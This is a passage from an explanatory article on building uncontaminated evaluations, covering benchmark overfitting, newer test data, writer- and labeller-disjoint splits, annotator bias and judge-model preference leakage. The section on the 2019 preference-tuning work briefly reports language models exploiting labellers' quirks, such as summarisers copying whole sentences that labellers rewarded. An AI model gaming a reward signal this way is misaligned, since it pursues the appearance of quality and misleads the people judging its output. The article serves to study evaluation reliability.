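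Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the low IFBench scores that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging. One allows only words whose length is a prime number, and another requires exactly two statements for every question. A model that had never been exposed to IFEval would presumably also find these harder than staying under ten sentences, so overfitting can't explain all of the 56-point difference for the Tülu model before training.

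The number of constraints per prompt, one kind of difficulty, does not explain the difference, because IFBench averages fewer than IFEval (about 1.15 against 1.54). *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 256 IFBench prompts have one constraint and 44 have two, while 305 IFEval prompts have one, 179 have two and 57 have three.

Experiments that change only the training data provide better evidence, because the difficulty of both tests stays the same. Lambert and colleagues removed a batch of synthetic data, part of which taught precise instruction following, from the training of the small Tülu 3 model. The IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while the IFEval-OOD score went from 17.6 to 18.0. The removed data had therefore added about 19 points on IFEval without improving performance on other constraints. IFEval-OOD was still easy enough to register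 an improvement, since preference tuning later raised the score to 23.9.

Pyatkin and colleagues found something similar within IFEval. They trained models on IFEval's constraints with different numbers, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences where the test sets a limit between 1 and 20. These models consistently did worse on the test than models trained on the test's own numbers, but models trained on a wider range that included those numbers did as well or better. In another experiment, adding progressively more of IFEval's constraints to the training data helped most on IFEval and made less difference on IFBench.

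The overfitting is real, but nobody knows how much of the gap it explains. To find out, a test builder would need new constraints about as easy as IFEval's for a model trained on neither set.

IFBench has since become a target itself. Ai2 reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, added it to the index it uses to rank models. In 2025 GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Price Per Token, a site that republishes data from Artificial Analysis, listed MiniMax M3 in first place with 82.9% on December 2, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* still calls the constraints "out-of-domain", but the list is public, so the score can't show whether models have become better at following unfamiliar constraints or have practised these 58.

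A newer open release, *LIFT* (2026), publishes a training set and the code that generates its items, and criticises benchmarks such as FollowBench for being "hand-authored and frozen". The code lets a team make fresh items whenever the old ones leak. But developers can also train on the code's output, in which case fresh items avoid repeating the training items but still come from the same generator.

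### Newer material from the same sources

A team that trained on public material can go back to the same places later and collect what has appeared since. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, did this for models that look at a figure and write TikZ code, the drawing commands that reproduce it in LaTeX. Their training data came from the existing DaTikZ-V4 collection. For the test, they collected records dated January to mid-July 2026 from the same kinds of source (arXiv papers, GitHub and the question site TeX StackExchange) and reviewed every item by hand. They used 150 of the 1,095 items to choose between versions of the model and kept the other 945 for the final result.

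That reserve proved useful because the chosen version produced code that rendered for 96.7% of the 150 figures but only 92.7% of the 945. Some drop is normal when a team picks the best of several versions using a small set.

A date limit is easy to apply and removes most item overlap, but the sources, selection rules, format and many of the authors stay the same. This route therefore suits claims about new items from a known pipeline.

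A model's score on a separately collected test set can fall after fine-tuning. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on 3,851 examples from DaTikZ-V4, the share of test figures that rendered fell from 71.6% to 64.7%. The newer figures may differ from the old ones, or the training may have been poor. Scoring the model on a random split of the old collection as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

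The date on a record is not always the date of its content. An author can reuse a 2023 diagram in a 2026 paper, so the duplicate check is still necessary. If more people now write TikZ with the help of a language model, the newer items also come partly from a different kind of writer, whether or not the builder wanted that. The team also has to wait until enough material has accumulated.

### Items from a different model

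Generating the items with a model is the fastest route, since a model can write 2,000 requests in the time a person needs for a few. If a model also wrote the training items, the builder should use a different one for the test, because each model tends to phrase things in its own way. For example, if the engineer had asked a model for harmful requests instead of pasting a template, it might have phrased nearly all of them as complete, polite questions that name the harm outright. If the same model also wrote the test, that phrasing could serve as a shortcut, as the opening line did.

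Changing the generator does not remove biases that enter at other stages. If two models expand the same list of 50 ideas, the test covers the same 50 harms as the training data, often with the same nouns. If the same filter deletes every request on which a judge model gives an uncertain verdict, neither set contains borderline cases, and the test overstates the classifier's accuracy. Both models may also refuse to write the worst requests, which are then missing from both sets with no record of the gap. A builder who changes the generator should therefore also draw up a new list of ideas, log every refusal and deletion, and have people write the requests the models refused to write.

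How much can a test from other models reveal? Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *RoSE*, provide some evidence, although they had a different aim. They wanted to choose the best model for generating training data in languages that have no human-labelled test set. Their method trains a small classifier on text from one generator and tests it on text from all the others. With k generators, and Dⱼ for the labelled text that generator j produced, the score of generator i is

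RoSE(i) = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} F1(classifier trained on Dᵢ, tested on Dⱼ).

The researchers repeat this ten times for each generator and choose the one with the highest mean. They tested six openly available models on three tasks (recognising sentiment, topic and a user's intent) in 11 languages, including English, Welsh and Telugu. Human-labelled data existed for these 33 combinations of task and language, so they could check the choice. RoSE picked the best generator in 20 of the 33, compared with 12 for always taking the largest model. On human text, classifiers trained on the output of RoSE's choice scored on average 0.76 F1 points lower than those trained on the best generator's output. For the largest-model rule, the loss was 2.52 points.

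Text from other models can thus help to rank training sets, which is a weaker use than certifying a classifier. The correlation between RoSE scores and scores on human text was about 0.6, so a classifier could do well on every model's text and still do badly on text written by people.

The six generators were also not fully separate. They all followed the same generation procedure, revised their own output, and saw ten human examples in the prompt. Two pairs came from the same model families. When Cegin and colleagues left out the human examples, classifiers lost 8.45 F1 points on human text, and three simpler measures chose generators better than RoSE did. They think the examples work by making the synthetic text more like human text. This is awkward for test builders, because the synthetic test and the training data both derive from the examples that make the test informative. Giving each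 generator its own examples, from different people, would reduce this overlap, though Cegin and colleagues did not try it.

The number of generators also matters. RoSE's choices were erratic when two randomly chosen generators supplied the test text, but with three or more it beat all the alternatives. This is a reason to test the harmful-request classifier on requests from several generators from different families, plus a few hundred written by people who have seen none of the generators' output. If the classifier does much worse on the human requests than on the synthetic ones, the team should not report the synthetic score as evidence of how it performs on real users' requests.

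## Using different people to write the items

People who write test items leave patterns in them, just as models do. Someone who writes 50 questions in an afternoon tends to reuse the same openings and kinds of wrong answer. When these patterns correlate with the label, a model can use them as shortcuts, and a random split can't reveal this.

Suppose the engineer had asked two colleagues for requests instead of pasting a template. One wrote most of the harmful requests, always in lower case, and the other wrote most of the harmless ones, with capitals. Capital letters would then predict the label. Real collections can be almost this lopsided. According to *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018), three users wrote the bulk of the hateful tweets in one corpus. One wrote 1,927 tweets labelled "racist", and the other two wrote 1,320 and 964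 labelled "sexist". A classifier could find most of the hateful tweets by recognising these three users.

The usual remedy is a writer-disjoint split, in which no one writes items for both the training set and the test set. A team can re-split an existing collection by writer or recruit new people to write the test items.

### Writer effects in three datasets

The 2019 study by Geva and colleagues is the main source for this practice. They obtained identifiers showing who wrote each item in three English datasets. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A model has to identify which of the three relations holds. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions, including the wrong answers, from a given scientific fact. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that connect two everyday concepts. A few people wrote most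 of the items in the two question datasets, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

The researchers trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, in three experiments. They first attached the writer's identifier to every item. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, even though knowing who wrote a question shouldn't help answer it. The rise on CommonsenseQA could easily be chance (p = 0.12). An identifier can help if, for instance, one writer's correct answers are usually the longest and another's the shortest.

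In the second experiment, BERT predicted the writer from the text alone, choosing among the five most prolific writers and "other". On CommonsenseQA it identified the top five with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, and on OpenBookQA it scored 0.8 for the most prolific writer. On MNLI the scores were below 0.5. In the question datasets, a model can therefore often identify the writer without being given an identifier.

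For the third experiment, Geva and colleagues made ten writer-disjoint splits of each dataset. Five splits each held out one of the most prolific writers, and the other five each held out a group of five people who had each written little. The researchers compared accuracy on each split with accuracy on a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Items | Writers | Accuracy without → with identifier | Change in points, one prolific writer held out | Change in points, five minor writers held out |
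|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 → 56.4 | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 → 55.3 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 → 84.5 | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of minor writers, by a mean of 16.7 points. The mean is a safer figure than the often-cited largest drop, 23 points, which comes from a group that wrote only about 44 items. That drop amounts to about ten questions, and it varied by 7.8 points (one standard deviation) across repeated runs. The CommonsenseQA groups were about as small, and accuracy rose for some and fell for others, so they show little. The MNLI groups wrote 6,000 items or more, and their results hardly varied between runs. The MNLI differences are probably real, but they may have nothing to do with the writers' habits.

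### Separating a writer's habits from a writer's difficulty

A model can do badly on a new writer's items because it hasn't learned that person's habits, or because that person writes hard questions. An easy writer can likewise hide a loss. The score on a writer-disjoint split combines both effects, so Geva and colleagues designed a test to separate them:

1. Hold out all the items by one prolific writer, train on the rest, and record the score on the held-out items.
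2. Move a random 10% of that writer's items into the training set, and delete as many other training items so that its size stays the same.
3. Train again and score the model on the writer's remaining items.
4. Repeat with 20% and 30%.

Giving the model a few more examples of the writer's questions should make its score recover quickly if it was unfamiliar with the writer's habits, but should change little if the questions are simply hard.

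On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five prolific writers once the model had seen how they wrote. This includes writers whose questions were easy enough that the model had already done better on them than on a random split. A builder who finds no drop on new writers therefore can't conclude that the model ignores writers' habits.

On MNLI the scores hardly changed, which suggests that its writers differed mostly in how difficult their items were. Geva and colleagues point to the dataset's size and to how the work was divided more evenly among its writers. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of sentences by hundreds of people has less to gain from learning any one person's style. BERT was also poor at recognizing MNLI's writers, which fits this explanation.

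The researchers ran this test only on the single-writer splits, so it doesn't directly explain the large drops for OpenBookQA's minor writers. Moving a writer's items into training also exposes the model to the writer's topics, not just their style. If someone wrote several questions about magnets, the model may have learned something about magnets too.

### Later tests with new writers

In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found similar effects in TVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about clips from television shows. They gave the language model RoBERTa each question and its five possible answers, but no video or subtitles. Guessing would score 20%, and anything a model scores above that must come mostly from the wording, with some from common sense.

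RoBERTa scored 50.6% when items by the ten most prolific writers appeared in both training and validation. The researchers then trained it on items by nine of these writers and tested it on items by the tenth, repeating this for each writer. The score was between 1.7 and 20.6 points lower for nine of the writers and 23.2 points higher for the other.

These changes again reflect both the writers' habits and the difficulty of their questions, as a further experiment shows. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each writer on 1,980 of that person's questions and tested it on another 220. The table compares these scores with the held-out scores for the four writers whose own-question results they discuss.

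| Writer | Trained on the same writer | Trained on the other nine | Held-out score minus 50.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% | +23.2 |
| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% | −1.7 |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% | −20.1 |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% | −20.6 |

The largest drops were for w24 and w313, whose questions were hard even for a model trained on them, so a lack of familiarity can't explain those drops. Writer w118 shows an apparent gain, but RoBERTa did 16 points better after training on that person's own questions, although this comparison is rough because the training sets also differed in size. The average change across all ten writers is a drop of 8.2 points. This is a fairer estimate because differences in difficulty cancel if the shared split drew equally on every writer.

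Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, is unusual because its makers planned for new writers from the start. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the same task as MNLI but paid workers to write sentences that a model would label wrongly. They did this in three rounds, each with a stronger model to fool, and reserved some workers' items for the test set. They report "negligible differences" on these workers' items and conclude that their models don't rely too much on writing style. Their own results point the other way:

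| ANLI rounds in the training data | BERT, whole test set | BERT, test-only writers | RoBERTa, whole test set | RoBERTa, test-only writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 19.9 | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| 1 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 35.8 | 36.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 44.6 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 41.4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Models that had never trained on ANLI did about equally well on both sets of items, which suggests that the test-only writers' items weren't harder. A gap of about four points appeared as the models trained on more items by the other workers. After training on all three rounds, a third model, XLNet, scored 55.1 on the whole test set and 52.0 on the test-only writers' items. The whole test set includes those items, so the gap between them and the familiar writers' items must be larger than 3.1 points.

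Two things weaken this reading. The models without ANLI training scored at or below the 33% expected from guessing, and scores that low give little evidence about which items are harder. All the models also took the same test, so their agreement could partly reflect a few odd items.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), a hate speech project, is the closest case to the harmful-request classifier. Twenty trained people wrote about 41,000 hateful and harmless posts over four rounds while trying to fool a model. In the second round, the model did well when every writer appeared in both the training and test data. Performance "dropped substantially" when some writers appeared only in the test data, though the paper gives no figure. The team then built its test sets so that about half the items came from people absent from the training data.

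### Why new writers are not enough

New writers may repeat the old patterns if they read the old instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected the instructions given to workers for 14 benchmarks, mostly of question answering. The instructions contained about eight example items on average. For each benchmark, the researchers searched the examples for repeated phrases of two or more words, merged similar ones and called the most frequent one the "dominant pattern". They then counted how often it occurred in the finished dataset.

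On average, the dominant pattern covered 73% of the example items and about 60% of the collected ones. In MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, all three example questions about duration began with "how long", as did 88% of those the workers wrote. Workers sometimes used a pattern more often than the examples did. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell whom or what a phrase refers to, about 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. If all the writers read the same instruction sheet, such a pattern will appear in both the training and test sets even when no writer contributes to both.

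To see how this affects scores, Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes each of the language models T5 and BART. They trained each model once on only the items with the pattern and once on all items, then tested each version separately on items with and without the pattern. The table gives mean F1 scores on the six benchmarks used to test all four models.

| Model | Pattern items only: test with pattern | Pattern items only: test without | All items: test with pattern | All items: test without |
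|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 52.6 | 44.0 | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| T5-large | 54.5 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| BART-base | 46.6 | 33.6 | 46.9 | 42.0 |
| BART-large | 49.2 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 42.1 |

Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction patterns, but their headline comparison exaggerates this. After training only on items with the pattern, the smaller models' average score is 24.5% lower on items without it. That average includes a seventh benchmark, DROP, on which they ran NumNet+ instead of either size of T5. On the other six benchmarks, T5-base's score is about 16% lower, compared with 8.3% for T5-large, so size did help T5. It helped BART much less, and after training on all items the two BART models had the same gap of 4.9 points.

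Items without the pattern might also be harder, as with the difficult writers, but results on DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic on a passage, show that they aren't always. After training only on pattern items, such as "how many field goals", the model NumNet+ scored 75.7 on pattern items and 31.8 on the rest. After training on the whole collection, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The other items were no harder once the model had trained on some of them, although the training set was also more than 50% larger.

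A small experiment shows that example items in the instructions cause part of the problem. Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students in language processing to write five questions each for MC-TACO's duration task and for Quoref, with or without examples. Ten people responded. The share of duration questions that used "how long" was 68% with examples and 38% without. The 38% presumably comes from the task itself, since "how long" is the natural way to ask about a duration. For Quoref, the share of questions that asked for a name was 32% with examples and 8% without. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the change was large in both tasks.

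### Do larger models still show writer effects?

BERT, T5 and BART are far smaller than today's leading models. A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains a current large model on items by some writers and compares its scores on items by those writers and by new ones.

Recent work on identifying authors addresses part of the question. *GerAV* (2026) trained language models to judge whether German texts had the same author, and found that performance rose with model size. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave language models samples of several authors' writing and asked them, without further training, to match new texts to authors. The best accuracy was 43.3% on one set of authors. So larger models can detect style, and training seems to make them good at it, but neither study tests whether models use style to predict other labels.

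The risk probably depends more on how a team uses a model than on its size. A large model can't have learned the writers' habits from a collection it wasn't trained on, but the same model could easily learn them if a team fine-tuned it on 20,000 requests by a dozen people. Until somebody runs the experiment on current models, a builder who fine-tunes should assume that the effect persists.

### Rules for recruiting writers

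These findings lead to a few rules for the people who write the test items. (People who only label items need separate precautions.)

1. Recruit separately. Use a different channel from the one that supplied the training writers, ask every candidate whether they worked on the training data, and compare account details with the old records. Two crowdwork projects on the same platform can easily hire the same person.

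2. Limit the number of items per writer. In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), the makers of the question set StrategyQA set such a limit, kept recruiting new writers, and used different people for training and test. But only six people wrote the 490 test questions, so the score depends heavily on those six. For posts taken from the internet, *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) describes a dataset with at most 250 tweets per user for each label. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) reports a simple check on such data: its makers counted hateful comments per user and found a mean of 1.44, with only 28 users above ten.

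3. Have every writer produce both labels in equal numbers, as the design sheet requires. Recognising the writer then doesn't reveal the label, although a person may still write harmful and harmless requests in different ways.

4. Replace the example items or leave them out. If writers need help getting started, give each of them something different. StrategyQA's writers each received a term from Wikipedia, such as "silk", and the answer that their question should have. The most common three-word phrase appeared in roughly 1% of the questions, compared with 9.2% in HotpotQA, an earlier dataset. Writers of harmful and harmless requests could get a word such as "landlord" or "kitchen" in the same way.

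5. Look for templates while people are still writing. Vidgen and colleagues' writers began filling in frames that named a group and then insulted it, partly to cover many groups and partly to fool the model more often. The team banned the practice. Counting the most common openings in the first few hundred items would reveal it early.

6. Store a pseudonymous writer identifier with every item, along with the version of the instructions and any examples that the person saw. Yang and colleagues studied two video datasets but could analyse writers in only one, because the other had no identifiers available.

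The limit on items per writer also has a statistical purpose. If n items come from writers who each contribute m, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two items by the same writer, the test is about as informative as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. Take ρ = 0.05 as an invented value. The design sheet's 2,000 requests, with 20 from each of 100 people, are then worth about 1,030 independent ones. If ten people wrote 200 each, the same 2,000 requests would be worth about 180.

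If the classifier does badly on the new requests, the team can also use the stored identifiers to repeat Geva and colleagues' test. This means adding a tenth of the new writers' requests to the training data, removing the same number of old ones, and checking whether the score on the remaining new requests recovers. The added requests can't then be used to test that version of the classifier, so the team should commission extra ones to allow for this.

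## Using different labellers and graders

The 100 writers on the design sheet produce requests that are new to the classifier, but someone still has to label them as harmful or harmless. If the engineer who labelled the training data also labels these requests, a habit such as marking every mention of a knife as harmful carries over into the test, and the classifier's answers count as correct when they follow the same habit.

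### When the same people train and judge

OpenAI researchers had this problem in one of the first projects to train language models on people's preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had workers from the labelling company Scale AI choose the best of four texts. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained a language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly. Scale workers also judged the finished language model, a practice Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". A good result shows that the training has fitted these workers' judgements, but not that the judgements capture what the researchers wanted. Training also pushes the model to exploit any quirks in the labelling.

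Their summarising models, for example, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some apparently looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

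In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) responded by giving their labellers detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and continually checking the labels against their own. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Labellers were choosing between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%, so these figures aren't comparable with the 2019 ones. Close supervision brings labels nearer to what the researchers intend, but it also gives all the labellers the same reading of the rules, including any mistakes in it.

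### The InstructGPT labeller test

A labeller-disjoint test uses labellers who did not label any of the training data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues ran an early one while building InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on people's rankings of its answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 labellers through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork.

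1. They divided the labellers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data.
2. They trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups.
3. They measured how often it predicted which answer a labeller preferred, both for the four training groups and for the fifth group.
4. They repeated this until each group had been the fifth, using three random seeds.

The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. An appendix gives the two figures the other way round, almost certainly by mistake, since the main text calls the change "a small decrease" and both passages conclude that the models generalise well.

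Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models lost 2.8 of their 22.4 points above chance, or one eighth, when tested on the held-out group. Most of what they had learned therefore applied to all five groups. But the groups had more in common than good judgement. They came from the same vendors, had passed a screening test that favoured people who agreed with the researchers, and could ask the same researchers about difficult cases. If all of them had picked up the same quirk from the instructions, it would have raised both scores and left the difference unchanged. The test shows only that the reward models transfer to new people from the same pool under the same instructions.

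Ouyang and colleagues also hired some new labellers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. This is a slightly wider test, but GPT-3 was a weak baseline. The training labellers chose the largest InstructGPT over it 85% of the time, and people with considerably different tastes could still share a preference that strong.

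### Levels of separation

A builder can separate the test labellers from the training labellers at four levels, alone or in combination.

| Level | What changes | A quirk it could expose | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people | The individuals | One person flags every mention of a knife | Recruitment, instructions, supervision |
| New vendor | Recruitment, pay, screening | A workforce misses threats made in slang | Instructions and the researchers who explain them |
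| New guidelines | Instruction sheet, examples, answers to questions | An example on the old sheet led everyone to flag medical questions | The written policy |
| New expertise | The knowledge that labellers bring | Laypeople miss a dangerous step in a chemistry question | The written policy |

New guidelines need the most care. A builder can explain the same policy in new words and with new examples, but changing its priorities changes what the test measures. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but Ouyang and colleagues told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared more about those. This was reasonable, but it meant that a difference between training and final results could come from the model or from the new priorities.

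Neither labeller test for InstructGPT changed the vendor, the guidelines or the labellers' expertise. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that a different workforce can change the labels. The study used Wikipedia comments, each labelled by about ten people, and kept those that both native and non-native speakers of English had labelled. Native speakers called 16.9% of the comments toxic and 23.2% aggressive, compared with 11.8% and 16.1% for non-native speakers.

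Suppose a vendor with mostly non-native speakers labels the training data and marks 11.8% of comments as toxic, while a vendor with mostly native speakers labels the test data and marks 16.9%. A classifier that learns to flag 11.8% of comments will disagree with the test labels on at least 5 comments in every 100, which limits its score however well it has learned its task.

Language may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups could also differ in other ways. For example, people with a bachelor's degree called fewer comments toxic than people without one, but education had no significant effect when Liu and colleagues analysed it together with gender, age and language.

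### Splitting by text and by labeller

For subjective tasks, a team can keep either the test texts or the test labellers out of training, and the two splits can give very different results. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two splits on five English datasets, in which 2,600 people gave about 147,000 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, to predict the rating that a particular person gave to a particular text. The model received the text alone, or the text with the person's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

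When they split by text, so that the same people appeared in training and test, the identifying number greatly improved predictions on all five tasks, and demographic details helped a little. When they split by labeller, neither made a noticeable difference. An unfamiliar number can't help, but demographic details could have if the model had learned how different groups rate. A further analysis of the first split showed that these details had helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. The model had used the traits as another kind of identifying number and had learned little about how, say, older people rate politeness.

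If the training and test sets contain different texts but share labellers, a model can score higher by learning those labellers' habits. Most classifiers aren't given a labeller's ID, and labellers, unlike item writers, leave no trace of their habits in the text, but other clues can identify them. For example, the topic identifies the labeller if one person labelled every request about weapons. A model can also learn the group's average habits without identifying individual labellers.

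A weakness of splitting by labeller is that the same texts can appear in both training and test sets. In the safety data, all 350 conversations did. To test on new texts and new labellers together, a team has to hold out both. This loses a lot of data, because the team must discard the training labellers' ratings of the test texts and the test labellers' ratings of the training texts.

In the cleanest design for the harmful-request classifier, both the engineer and the new labellers label all 2,000 new requests without seeing each other's answers. The team then scores the classifier against each set of labels. The requests are identical, so any difference between the two scores must come from the labels.

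### How disagreement limits the score

If labellers disagree, even the best possible classifier will lose points. Let pᵢ be the share of labellers who would call request i harmful. When the label of each request comes from one labeller chosen at random, no classifier that sees only the text can expect to score more than

ceiling = (1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

Suppose all labellers agree on 800 of 1,000 requests, and 70% of them would call each of the other 200 harmful. If one labeller labels each request, a system does best by flagging all 200, which gives an expected accuracy of (800 + 0.7 × 200) / 1,000 = 94%. Using the majority vote of three labellers for each request would raise this maximum to 95.7%.

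Now suppose a new group of labellers agrees on the same 800 requests, but only 40% of them would call each of the other 200 harmful. The classifier that scored 94% now scores 88%. A classifier that always matched the new group's majority view would score 92%. Of the six points lost, two come from greater disagreement within the new group and four from the difference between the groups' majorities. A team that has only one label per request can't separate these two causes, so at least a few hundred requests should have several labels each.

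Published agreement rates give only a rough idea of the ceiling. If two randomly chosen labellers make the same choice between two options with probability A, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. It equals A if each item is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper limit if every item divides labellers in the same proportion. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 72.6% and about 84%. If that rate also applies to the items in the five-group test, the reward models' 72.4% could be almost at the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

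### Anchor items

Labellers also change their standards over time, and a new group may start with different ones. Researchers can detect these shifts by having every group label the same fixed set of texts, called anchor items, mixed in with ordinary work so that nobody treats them differently. Ziegler and colleagues similarly sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each, but to estimate agreement rather than to track changes.

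Suppose the old group called 84 of 200 anchor requests harmful and the new group calls 104 of them harmful. Because the texts are the same, the difference comes from the labelling. The team should then count the labels that changed in each direction. If 26 requests went from harmless to harmful and six went the other way, the new group is stricter, because random disagreement would rarely produce such an uneven split (p ≈ 0.0005). If 60 had gone from harmless to harmful and 40 the other way, the net shift would still be 20 requests, but the bigger problem would be that the groups disagree about half the set.

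The old group should label the anchors again at the same time as the new group. If the old group has also become stricter, the cause may be something that affects everybody, such as a news story or a revised instruction sheet. The team should keep the anchors out of the training data and never discuss them with labellers, or agreement on the anchors will improve while the other labels don't change. Labellers may remember unusual requests, so it helps to leave some weeks between rounds and replace a few anchors each time.

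### Preference leakage

Many teams now use a language model instead of people to judge open-ended answers. This model can have the same kind of connection to the training data as Scale's workers had in 2019. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when one model writes the training data for a second model, the "student", and a related model then judges the student. They define preference leakage as a rise in the student's score that comes from this relationship and not from the quality of its answers. They distinguish three kinds of relationship:

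- The generator and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on that model's output.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They then paired the trained copies and had GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judge which copy in each pair gave the better answer to questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

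Let WR(i, j) be the percentage of comparisons that student i wins when model j is the judge, where student i learned from model i. The leakage score for a pair is

PLS(i, j) = ½ [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ],

where AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). For example, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was. The average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o rated its own student 19.9% above the average. The same calculation for Gemini and its student gives 16.9%, and the mean of the two is the leakage score of 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score roughly equals the difference between the two judges' verdicts in percentage points.

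| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 show almost no leakage, and every large score involves Gemini. The leakage score can't show which judge is responsible, because it compares the judges only with each other. The researchers therefore had three people compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with their choices, Gemini favoured its own students the most, and Llama 3.3 favoured its own the least. All three models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

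More distant relationships between the generator and the judge caused less leakage. Using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues found an average leakage score of 23.6% when the same model was both generator and judge. When the generator had inherited from the judge, the score was 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts. It fell to 8.9% for close relatives, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and to 2.8% for more distant ones, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Leakage also rose with the share of generated text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

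The student models seem to pick up their generator's style. A small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge to identify an answer's origin is no safeguard.

### Remedies for related graders

Li and colleagues tried to remove the judge's bias, which they measured on comparisons that people had already decided. Their "error bias" is the rate at which the judge wrongly preferred the related answer minus the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other one. Each rate is a percentage of the cases where that mistake was possible, and a score of zero means the two rates are equal. Without any remedy, the error bias was 17.8 percentage points.

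| Remedy | Error bias | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the judge against favouring its own kind | 18.3 | The bias is as large as before |
| Have it reason step by step | 15.6 | Most of the bias remains |
| Paraphrase the text before judging | 18.7 | The bias is as large as before, and rewriting may alter the answers |
| Apply one correction to all verdicts | 20.7 | The bias varies between cases, so a single correction can miss it |
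| Apply a correction estimated from similar cases | 7.3 | Some bias remains, and each new kind of question needs similar cases |

In another experiment, rewriting answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Paraphrasing may thus bring two judges closer to each other without bringing either closer to people. There is also a doubt about the data behind the error-bias figures. The main text says a student model of GPT-4 wrote one answer in each pair, but an appendix adds that GPT-4 itself wrote the other. If so, the test may partly measure a judge's bias towards its own answers, which is a different problem.

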